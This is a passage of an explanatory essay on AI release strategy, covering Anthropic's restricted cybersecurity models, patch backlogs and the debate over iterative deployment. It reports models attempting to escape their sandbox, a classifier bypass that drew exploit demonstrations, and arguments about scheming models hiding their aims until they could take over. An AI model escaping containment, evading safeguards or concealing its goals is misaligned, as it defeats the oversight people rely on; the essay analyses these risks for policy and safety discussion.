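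Other organisations spent the next two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most partners' code could affect more than 100 million people. It had admitted about 200 organisations, but thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools.

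### Toner's adaptation buffer

Before Mythos existed, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, had explained the purpose of such a head start in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that advanced AI could help terrorists attack infrastructure or make biological weapons, and that nobody can yet reliably stop every attempt. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must indefinitely keep such models from spreading. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had argued for doing so by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models.

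Toner's objection depends on which of two targets a policy has. A *frontier target* is the most advanced AI at any given time, whatever it can do. Training it takes enormous computing power, so a government has only a few developers to watch. A *fixed-capability target* is a particular level of ability, such as enough to help a novice hack a power grid. Reaching that level is very expensive for the first developer, but the cost then falls quickly.

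If the first developer pays K and the cost falls by a factor of r each year, a group with budget b can afford the same capability after

t = ln(K ÷ b) ÷ ln r

years. Suppose K is $1 billion and the cost falls tenfold a year (both figures are invented). A group with $100 million waits one year and a group with $1 million waits three. Anyone who can download or steal the weights doesn't have to wait for training costs to fall at all.

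Toner asks readers to imagine that building a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching large stocks and enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Restrictions on a fixed AI capability would likewise become more invasive and less effective over time.

She proposes using the adaptation buffer, the delay before a capability spreads, to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. Much of this preparation requires no AI. Governments and companies could train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the best models into defensive tools and plan how to recover from a large attack. To defend against biological threats, they could screen DNA orders, develop vaccines and stockpile protective equipment.

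Limited restrictions can lengthen a buffer by delaying wide availability, and Toner supports some of them. Better forecasts can also lengthen it by letting preparation start sooner, so she welcomes trials that measure how much models help people make biological weapons.

Toner doesn't promise that this will work. Several threats could arrive at once, or a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. Her argument also doesn't apply to frontier targets or to *loss of control*, the danger that powerful AI systems escape human control. She is much less confident that adaptation would work for loss of control, because societies have long experience of bad people using dangerous tools but none of machines more capable than humans.

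### Repair was slower than discovery

For Glasswing to succeed, someone has to find each flaw, check that it is real, tell the software's maintainers, and write a repair, called a *patch*, which users then have to install. The slowest of these steps limits how much safer people get.

By late May, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, and several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic had also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

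| Serious open-source vulnerabilities, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include some that Anthropic reported without checking because the maintainers had asked for everything. Only 14% of the reported flaws had been patched, partly because most reports were recent. Some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, so the problem was more the number of bugs waiting than the work each one required.

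Companies repaired their own code much faster than open-source projects did. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic says they were faster largely because open-source patches usually depend on volunteers. Having staff responsible for the code apparently mattered more for repairs than having the strongest model.

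The gap then widened. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracked the public ledger where Anthropic records these open-source findings.

| Anthropic's ledger | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |
| Fixed | 202 | 217 |

In those eight weeks the ledger gained about 215 findings a day and one fix every four days. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the analysis, calls this a "staggering failure". Fixes amount to only 0.6% of all findings, but this figure is unfair to the maintainers because they had not yet heard about most of the flaws. A better measure, based on the breakdown in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), is that maintainers had fixed 217 of the approximately 5,080 valid flaws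 reported to them, or 4%.

Even 4% is probably too low. Some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and Garrity himself found 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities that he could credit to Anthropic. He also thinks the duplicates show that other people found and fixed the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending, in which case some repairs are not recorded in the ledger.

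The ledger also leaves out the partners' own code. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) cites a much larger figure from a survey of some of the partners: at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities found between April and July. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. But the figure counts discoveries rather than repairs, so it can't show how much safer the partners became.

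Anthropic agrees about the bottleneck. In early October it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws from its open-source scans and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. At that pace, the rest would take two years or more. It then launched OSS Scanner, which lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. This speeds up reporting but shifts the checking to maintainers, who were already short of time.

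Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had gone through by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were still undecided. According to the ledger, 94.2% of findings were real. Results from one project can't refute that figure, particularly if nobody had reviewed the reports before they were sent, but Stenberg still had to sort through them.

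### One model with several levels of access

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Both versions use the same underlying model. In Fable, separate AI systems called *classifiers* check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. When they flag a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. For either version, Anthropic charged $10 for a million tokens of input and $50 for a million of output, down from $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview.

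A single model can therefore have a different N(c) curve in each field. For ordinary programming, Fable gave paying customers around the world a level of capability that about 200 organisations had already been using. For hacking, those customers stayed at the level of Opus 4.8. Whether Anthropic had released a Mythos-class model to the public depends on the field, because it had done so for accountants and programmers but not for security researchers.

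The access restriction then depends entirely on the classifiers. Anthropic set them to block many probably harmless requests, so that a person who tricked them slightly would still get nothing dangerous. Over 1,000 hours of paid bug-hunting produced no *universal jailbreak*, a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, although AISI made progress towards one in a short test.

Three days after the launch, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US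 official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable to identify some software flaws and to demonstrate how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms in everyday coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

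This account comes mostly from Anthropic, which had a great deal to lose in the dispute. But the government let the same model return after a change to its safeguards, which suggests that officials objected to the access and not to the model's existence. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Americans also lost access to Fable for nearly three weeks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

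In August, Anthropic found a way to share some of Mythos's output without giving people direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest danger because a malicious user can steer the model. Someone who receives only a list of flaws in their own code and suggested patches has much less opportunity to do harm. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers for security teams that pass its checks.

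| Level of access from October 2026 | Who can get it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| General | Paying customers | Fable, with a weaker model answering flagged requests |
| Claude Security | Business customers on the Enterprise plan | Mythos scans of their own code and suggested patches |
| Defense | Vetted security teams | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software and confirming flaws |
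| Red Team | Vetted security teams | The same, plus authorised test attacks |
| Specialized | A few verified organisations, including existing Glasswing members | The fewest safeguards |

Anthropic tested the tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 the same 50 cybersecurity tasks at each of three levels of customer access. Without special access, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. In the Defense tier, they blocked 46. In the Red Team tier, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did with no safeguards.

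Version 5.2, released in November, combined a capability step with a one-fifth cut in Fable's price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a score of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. But most Claude applications still sent flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, the same substitute as in June. The gap between what approved and ordinary users could do in cybersecurity therefore grew.

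Anthropic also reported that the new version tried less often to escape its *sandbox*, the sealed-off environment for running a model safely (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Vetting customers does little to prevent these attempts, which are the kind of problem Toner left out of her argument.

### How long the buffer lasted

In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. At least one rival, OpenAI, seems to have come close by the early end of that range. Its GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% in the November comparison, almost the same as Mythos 5.1. But each company's models attempted different tasks, so the scores are only rough evidence that OpenAI had caught up with Mythos 5.1, which came out the same autumn.

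Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models lag six to seven months behind in computer security, which would put them near Mythos Preview's level in October or November. That assumes the usual lag holds after an unusually large step, which nobody has established. Kimi K2.7's success in June is poor evidence that open-weight models reached that level sooner, because the flaws in the Amazon report were simple. Public models could already find flaws like those, so holding back Mythos Preview never provided a buffer against them.

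Six months is enough for a well-staffed company to patch a flaw and for its users to update. By convention, people who find a vulnerability make it public after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. A flaw found on the day of the April announcement would have become public by 6 July at the latest, leaving users three more months to update. Mozilla was faster than that. The open-source backlog, at two years or more, is longer than any plausible buffer. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

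### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The autumn's most alarming discovery was made without Mythos. On 21 October, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, released emergency patches for two critical flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that security researchers found them with the help of OpenAI and Google models. OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did.

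Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers had noticed several of the underlying bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026 the security firm Calif, working with AI, showed that they could be exploited. A capability step can thus make old software more dangerous without anyone introducing new bugs. Maintainers judged some bugs harmless based on what the attackers they knew could do, and they may now have to review those bugs again.

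News of the flaws leaked early. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts to exploit them before the patches came out. Organisations around the world rushed to patch, according to *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026), and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. By the end of the month, Whittaker thought the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacking.

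People still disagree about whether the alarm was justified. Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry overreacted to this and other flaws found by AI. The small number of attacks doesn't settle the question, because it could mean either that the patching worked or that the danger was exaggerated. But attempts were recorded before the patches, so it is hard to call the rush pointless.

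Defenders did well in an emergency that had a name, a patch and worldwide attention, but that is weaker evidence of how they will handle thousands of ordinary flaws. In the spring, three security organisations had already warned in a joint report that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, according to CyberScoop. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected its own patch counts to keep growing. Every patch needs testing before a hospital or bank can safely install it. AI can help write patches, but AI-written patches can introduce new security risks, according to research by 1Password and Veracode cited by The Hacker News.

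### Objections to holding Mythos back

Small defenders had the most reason to complain. A regional hospital could not join Glasswing in April, even though it might have old software and no security team. Anthropic can reply that such a hospital gains more from Microsoft's and Mozilla's patches than from a model it has no staff to operate. This argument is convincing for software that a partner maintains, but not for code the hospital commissioned itself. Anthropic also put $35 million in credits into a fund for open-source security in August and made OSS Scanner free, but credits don't give volunteers more time.

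OpenAI let people in on a broader basis. Axios describes a two-tier system, already running in June, in which the company vetted individual researchers as well as organisations before giving them models for defensive work. That helps a skilled person without a famous employer, but more users also mean more chances that one is dishonest or loses a password. If each approved user has a 0.1% chance of becoming a leak (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak is

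1 − 0.999ⁿ

or 18% with 200 users and almost 100% with 10,000. A broad programme therefore has to limit what one bad user can do, with monitoring and tiers, because vetting will eventually fail. Anthropic's October tiers moved it towards the same design. It is hard to say which company's approach has protected more people, since that would take figures for the flaws that each company's users repaired.

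Critics also complained that outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's claims. Garrity was surprised by how little evidence came with the launch, and he notes in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that the ledger appeared on 22 May and wasn't updated until about the start of September. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but it could have updated the totals during those three months without revealing them. At the launch it published *cryptographic hashes* of many of those details. These are short codes calculated from a text that let anyone confirm later that the text existed and hasn't changed. Hashes can prove that Anthropic had written a report by April, but not that the flaw in it was serious.

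Garrity adds that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, which he takes as a sign that Anthropic overstated the danger. That doesn't follow, because the programme's purpose is to find and fix flaws before attackers use them, though the low number doesn't prove that the programme succeeded either.

The last complaint is about Anthropic's commercial motives. Garrity wondered whether Glasswing was a marketing campaign, much as academics had suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity with GPT-2. The partners' free credits came with a price list for later use, and Anthropic sells Claude Security to companies worried by the threat it describes. VulnCheck also sells security information and has its own reasons to play down a competitor for attention. But Anthropic gave up two months of general sales of its best model, and when it released Fable, it blocked security customers from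 using the model's strongest skill. A company interested only in quick revenue would probably not have done that, though scarcity can also make a product more desirable. The 271 repairs in Firefox made the browser's users safer regardless of Anthropic's motives.

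## The dispute over which kind of step should be kept small

With Mythos, Anthropic took a large capability step and kept the access step small. OpenAI has usually argued for releasing each model widely and keeping capability steps small enough that the lessons of one model still apply to the next. Some critics want capability steps to stop. Others doubt that anyone can control either kind of step for long and would rather prepare society for both.

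### What iterative deployment assumes

As a way of making AI safer, iterative deployment rests on four premises, and they don't all depend on the same kind of step.

| Premise | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Using a model reveals failures that tests missed | Some real use, which can be a very small access step |
| Wider use reveals more failures | The size of the access step |
| Fixes for one model also work on the next | The size of the capability step |
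| Developers have time to make the fixes | The time between capability steps |

A company can therefore have a billion users and still learn little about its next model if that model can do things the last one couldn't. It can also learn little from improving its models in tiny steps if hardly anyone uses them.

A made-up example shows how the two kinds of step trade off. Suppose a model has 100 kinds of failure. Sixty of them affect one user in 100, thirty affect one in 10,000, and ten affect one in a million. The expected number of kinds that occur at least once among n users is

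60 · (1 − 0.99ⁿ) + 30 · (1 − 0.9999ⁿ) + 10 · (1 − 0.999999ⁿ)

Suppose also that the developer notices and fixes every kind that occurs. If the next model is similar, 90% of the fixes still work on it, but only 40% do if it is very different.

| Users | Kinds of failure found | Fixes that work on a similar model | Fixes that work on a very different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63 | 57 | 25 |
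| 100,000 | 91 | 82 | 36 |
| 100 million | 100 | 90 | 40 |

Going from 100,000 users to 100 million adds only eight working fixes when the next model is similar. With a large capability step, the developer loses more than half of its working fixes at any number of users. So once a fairly large and varied group is using the model, small capability steps matter more for the developer's own learning than a mass audience. But the calculation gives all failures equal weight, and a failure too rare for a trial to find can still hurt thousands of people, as GPT-4o's history suggests.

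Schools, courts and banks also need time to adapt, and they usually start adapting at the access step. Teachers, for example, get little practice in dealing with a model before their pupils can use it.

### OpenAI's case and its exceptions

In its 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI gave three purposes for iterative deployment: to learn about safety and misuse, to give society time to adapt, and to bring people the benefits of AI. The company thought the steady increase in models' usefulness had been good for safety because the world could get to know each new ability gradually.

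The company called the release of ChatGPT a "Rorschach test". It wrote that people who expected continuous progress saw the release as a chance to learn, while people who expected a sudden jump saw it as a setback for safety.

That explains only part of the disagreement. The question of whether progress is continuous is about capability, and ChatGPT's release hardly raised capability. Someone can expect perfectly smooth progress and still think the release did harm by drawing in money that sped it up.

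OpenAI also conceded that lessons from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. If a model's risks ever became unacceptable, OpenAI might test it in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only tools and technologies that the model had developed. Anthropic later did something close to the last of these when it gave customers a list of flaws in their code without giving them Mythos. OpenAI's argument for wide access therefore applies only while failures are mild enough to learn from.

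Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, accepts iterative deployment for current models but doubts that progress will stay smooth. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), he names GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 among several releases that felt like sudden changes. He expects more, and thinks new abilities could make safety methods stop working just as failures become more dangerous. He therefore wants companies to use each release partly to find out when to stop. OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing and handling dangerous abilities, guides such decisions. To serve this purpose, the rules would need to specify which results halt a release, and the company would have to obey them even when a competitor was ahead.

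### Learning from models too weak to take over

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think the lessons will fail to carry over exactly when they matter most. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in mental ability. In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 10*, they argue that developers have to align AI before it becomes able to kill everyone, and that the alignment has to last after that point. Developers can't test the alignment under the real conditions, because a failed test would leave nobody to learn from it.

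Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. You could first make Bob the mock dictator of a town to see whether he abused his power. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could still refuse him the job, so you would learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do with an army. A developer could try to trick an AI into believing that it had a real chance to take over. But to know whether the trick had worked, the developer would need a theory of how the AI thinks, and that theory would be untested on a superintelligence.

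The objection shows that iterative deployment depends on a fifth premise, that people survive the failures they learn from. It also makes access nearly irrelevant, since a billion people using a weak model still don't test a strong one. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the capability steps. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of their book, Clara Collier reports that they would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Frontier training runs use tens of thousands of chips.

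Collier answers that humanity gets only one attempt if there is a radical break between today's AI and superintelligence, and that the book barely argues for such a break. Developers would get several attempts if progress were continuous, even if it were fast. Collier points out that Yudkowsky once predicted AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent plenty of time there. Yudkowsky denies that the book's argument depends on a fast rise.

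Another review, *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, explains why continuity might help. Developers will release a long series of models, each a little more capable and independent than the last. If a tendency to deceive people and pursue hidden goals grows along the way, it should cause small accidents before large ones. The first visible failure would be the final one only if models hid their intentions perfectly for years while still making mistakes at everything else. If things went wrong anyway, people would have had many chances to prevent it and failed each time. The review also argues that if superintelligence needs a completely different design, it is probably further off and current AI is less dangerous.

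Yudkowsky replied beneath the review that moving smoothly from one situation to the other doesn't remove the need for lessons to hold in both. A later comment in the same discussion states the problem more exactly. Suppose that every scheming model (one that conceals aims its developers would reject) can reliably avoid detection above capability level X, that models could take over at a much higher level, Y, and that the schemers are willing to wait for one another. Developers can then catch schemers only below X, but their methods have to work up to Y. Capability can rise smoothly between the two levels without producing any informative failures. The schemers that developers catch may also be misleading evidence, because they are the ones that are bad at hiding.

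Continuity alone therefore can't settle the argument. Much depends on whether models learn to hide their aims reliably before or after they become powerful enough to take over. The review argues that visible failures will probably come well before that point, partly because one generation of models is unlikely to lie low for the benefit of a later one. That seems plausible, but nobody has established it.

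Some people who have released series of models also doubt that current success will carry over to more powerful ones. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Jan Leike, who led alignment at OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT, as saying that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects problems to be especially likely when AI goes from less to more powerful than humans, since it will then have many more possible actions, including ways to hide what it does. These warnings deserve some weight because both men's companies have depended on learning from earlier models.

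None of this makes disaster certain. Collier, commenting on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, wrote that she doesn't think gradual progress guarantees safety. She would agree that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high, but not that every present plan must fail. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* likewise accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's confidence of more than 98%. Lawfare's review lists three questions that the book leaves open, including what will happen before the first superhuman AI. The length of that period matters too. In a discussion of *The Problem*, which presents MIRI's position, one commenter argued that three years of work with AI near human level would make the likelihood of a takeover much more complicated to judge.

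The record of public releases can't settle this question, because every release so far came before AI could take over. It does show that lessons carry over unevenly from one model to the next. The tricks people used to get round GPT-3.5's rules remained useful evidence for GPT-4, but chatbot conversations in 2025 could not have revealed how an agent would misbehave during a long task. There is still a case for small capability steps despite the objection, because they at least give developers more chances to notice trouble. But a good record with weak models is not enough to show that a much stronger one is safe.

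### Preparing society for whatever spreads

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that restrictions on models will become less effective over time. It uses the term *capability-modifying interventions* for measures that affect which abilities developers build and who gets them, which includes limits on both capability steps and access steps. Adaptation takes both kinds of step as given and reduces the harm that follows. Climate policy makes a similar distinction between cutting emissions and adjusting to a warmer world.

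Their main reason, which Toner also gives, is that a fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper to reach. The computing to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the model's performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3. Safeguards also fail, and filtering out virology to keep it from terrorists also denies it to students.

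Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain that runs from developing an ability to its spread, its use, a first harm and the wider damage. Adaptation can break the chain at any of the last three links. Take criminals who use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into handing over secret files. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance). It can train staff to recognise such emails and limit who can open the files (defence). It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that the stolen material is worth less (remedy). In a simplified form,

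expected damage = attempts × share that succeed × damage from each success

In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts, 10% succeed, and each success causes $100,000 in damage, for a total of $10 million. If the company halves all three factors, the total falls to $1.25 million, so several modest measures can achieve a lot together. But if AI then becomes available to ten times as many criminals, who make ten times as many attempts, the total rises to $12.5 million, more than at the start.

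The size of access steps still matters even if society can adapt. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it gives society more time to adapt. They also warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond. Societies took decades, for example, to act against smoking after the danger was widely understood.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations often adopt AI slowly of their own accord. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* says that in safety-critical fields, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. One reason is that complex models are hard to test for every condition they may meet. For example, the health software company Epic had a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms.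 If hospitals adopt new tools slowly for such reasons, even a large capability step will reach patients in small steps.

By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still thought that people and organisations would set the pace, although they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they criticise both those who expect superintelligence to sweep all obstacles away and those who want to protect existing institutions from change. Drug trials, for example, may limit how fast AI can improve medicine, and they would treat that as a reason to ask whether trials can become faster and more efficient. They consider resilience, society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks, and want it to become central.

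However, slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from criminals, because attackers don't have to wait for an organisation to adopt a tool, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They still oppose lasting restrictions, and like Toner they expect such controls to become increasingly demanding. Public models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so to keep an ability scarce for longer, a government would have to control open weights and API access, and perhaps license every release. If training then suddenly became much cheaper, a society that had relied on those controls would be unprepared.

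The essay's main precedent is the automated search for software flaws. For years, *fuzzers*, which feed software unexpected input to see what breaks, have found flaws at a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, and they became core defensive tools, largely because defenders funded their development and knew their own systems better than attackers did.

This is encouraging for access to tools that find flaws, but the Glasswing backlog suggests that repairing flaws can be harder than finding them. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox also showed that a few months are worth more than the essay implies to an organisation ready to use them. The two sides are closer here than they sound, since Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could, if done well, give defenders more time, and that restricting access might help in the short run.

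They also explain that governments prefer restrictions because a president can act alone against a few AI companies, while resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. This makes resilience, their own remedy, less certain, since it depends on a kind of policymaking that they think the American government does badly.

Adaptation is also limited as a response to loss of control. Toner, who also favours adaptation, excluded loss of control from her argument. Bernardi and colleagues include it and suggest audits, human approval for grave decisions, and removing harmful AI systems from important roles. These measures can help while people are gradually losing control, but they depend on people still having enough power to carry them out.

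### Whether holding back makes the next step larger

Altman defended early release in a January 2023 interview, saying it was better to put out a weak and imperfect system like ChatGPT and improve it gradually than to confront society a few years later with whatever the whole industry had built by then. He thought the safest future was one in which powerful AI came soon but then improved slowly.

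If OpenAI had waited for GPT-4 before offering a general chatbot, the public would have started with the much stronger model. Releasing ChatGPT first gave people three and a half months with the weaker one. Schools noticed the problem in that time but had little chance to solve it.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped start the evaluation team that became METR, makes a related argument about neglected research in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). His example is agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task in steps. At the time, companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. He argued that if they spent only millions on agents, small investments later could suddenly make existing models much more powerful. Improving agents sooner would use up the easy improvements and leave less room for a sudden rise.

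He guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents would give back half a day later, and he thought any figure from 0 to 0.9 was reasonable. He also guessed that a day later on would be worth about twice as much to safety as a day now, because researchers could study systems closer to the dangerous ones. For governments the difference might be larger still, because they respond to what AI can already do. If g is the number of days returned and v is what each is worth compared with a day now, then

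net gain = g × v − 1

With g at 0.5 and v at 2, the net gain is zero. With the same v, Christiano's range for g gives a result between a loss of one day and a gain of 0.8 days. He said he was ambivalent about the effect on timing. He leaned slightly towards thinking better agents were good for safety, mainly because people can follow an agent's separate steps more easily than the workings of one larger model. He still advised against speeding up agents as a safety strategy.

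The argument can't justify speeding up everything. As Christiano notes, if all kinds of progress move forward by a day, powerful AI arrives a day sooner. Only speeding up neglected kinds of progress recovers any of that time, and agents are much less neglected now than in 2023.

It also supports access steps only indirectly. The overhang that OpenAI measured among its subscribers consists of abilities that people already have and don't use, while Christiano's consists largely of improvements that nobody has made yet. A popular chatbot reduces the first kind directly. It reduces the second only if its users or the investors it attracts look for those improvements, and closing the overhang that way is itself a capability step.

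*What just happened?* warns that goals such as "preventing overhangs" can let people at AI companies deceive themselves and others about why they are pushing ahead. This risk doesn't refute the argument for preventing overhangs, but it is a good reason to ask its proponents for numbers. Christiano gave some estimates, which came out about even.

### When access pays for capability

Mowshowitz thinks ChatGPT mainly acted as a "starting gun" for spending on AI. It also brought OpenAI money and attention and helped turn it into a product company. He thinks these effects have little to do with whether progress is continuous, so OpenAI's inkblot comparison leaves them out. Releases can also speed up rivals because competitors can copy a model's behaviour, and a habit of releasing models as soon as they are ready influences everyone's decisions.

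If he is right, two premises of iterative deployment work against each other. Wider access reveals more failures, but it can also bring the next capability step closer and leave less time to fix them. Suppose a company needs ten months to use what it learns from one model to improve training for the next (the figures are invented). With a year between models, it finishes two months early. If a popular release attracts enough money and competition to cut the interval to eight months, the company releases the next model before finishing that work, even though it has more evidence than before.

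Christiano thinks people exaggerate such effects. The developers most eager to build larger models were already pushing hard in 2023, and more enthusiasm couldn't immediately produce more chips or trained researchers. He also argues that early spending makes later growth harder. If somebody had spent $250 million to train GPT-4 in 2012, further progress would have been slower and easier to regulate because the next increase would have been so expensive.

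That may hold in the long run, but investors showed no sign of running out of money in the years after ChatGPT, judging by OpenAI's rising valuation. A valuation doesn't measure research spending, but there was still no visible sign of the time that early investment is supposed to give back.

The objection that a release can set off an investment race is strongest against a free, widely publicized consumer product. Before ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic had used a similar assistant for research and OpenAI had learned about misuse from GPT-3's customers, and neither started a race. A developer who wants evidence of how a model fails can often get much of it from a varied group of users, with far less publicity. The investment race results from extending access beyond such a group, and that extension has to be justified by its benefits to users and by what society learns.

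### Models that stay inside the company

A company can also take a capability step with almost no access step by letting only its own staff use a model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before it announced the model to the public. On the N(c) curve, such a step gives a few thousand employees a level of capability that nobody else has.

In July 2026 OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that limited internal use of a new model had exposed failures its tests had missed. The company said it paused access in response and restored it after strengthening its safeguards.

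This supports the premise that use reveals failures, and it shows that the use doesn't have to be public. Internal use has some advantages, since the company can record everything and stop the model immediately, and what it learns applies to the model it may release next. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about closed releases in general. He thinks they can responsibly go further than open ones because the developer has better options when something goes wrong.

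Employees are a poor sample of the public. They know how the model works, and few are likely to be teenagers in distress or people planning a fraud. A company that tests only on its staff will mostly find failures that occur in its own kind of work. Keeping a model internal also gives little protection if the danger is the model itself, since an AI that could escape its developer's control could do so before it had any customers.

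Internal capability could also grow faster than outsiders expect. Collier describes the *intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which AI becomes better than people at AI research and builds even better successors. If something like this happened inside a company, several large capability steps might pass before the public saw one of them. Developers would then have less time for fixes, and outside institutions would have had no practice. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility seriously and plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended AI research. In the first trials, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. But outsiders can usually test only the models they can access, so an internal model could be well ahead of the published results.

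People can learn about a model before they can use it. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that developers register large training runs and report how much computing power they use, and that governments and other outsiders help test models before release. Christiano made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of publishing what models can and can't do are five to ten times as large as the harm from speeding up AI progress. People who build the models already have a good sense of their abilities, so publishing this information mostly informs everyone else.

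The history of releases gives this idea mixed support. Programmers could buy access to models of the GPT-3.5 generation for months, but schools did nothing until pupils had the chatbot. Yet banks, software companies and governments were preparing for Mythos when only about 50 organisations could use it. Anthropic had told them about a specific danger that they employed people to deal with, and could show them flaws in their own software.
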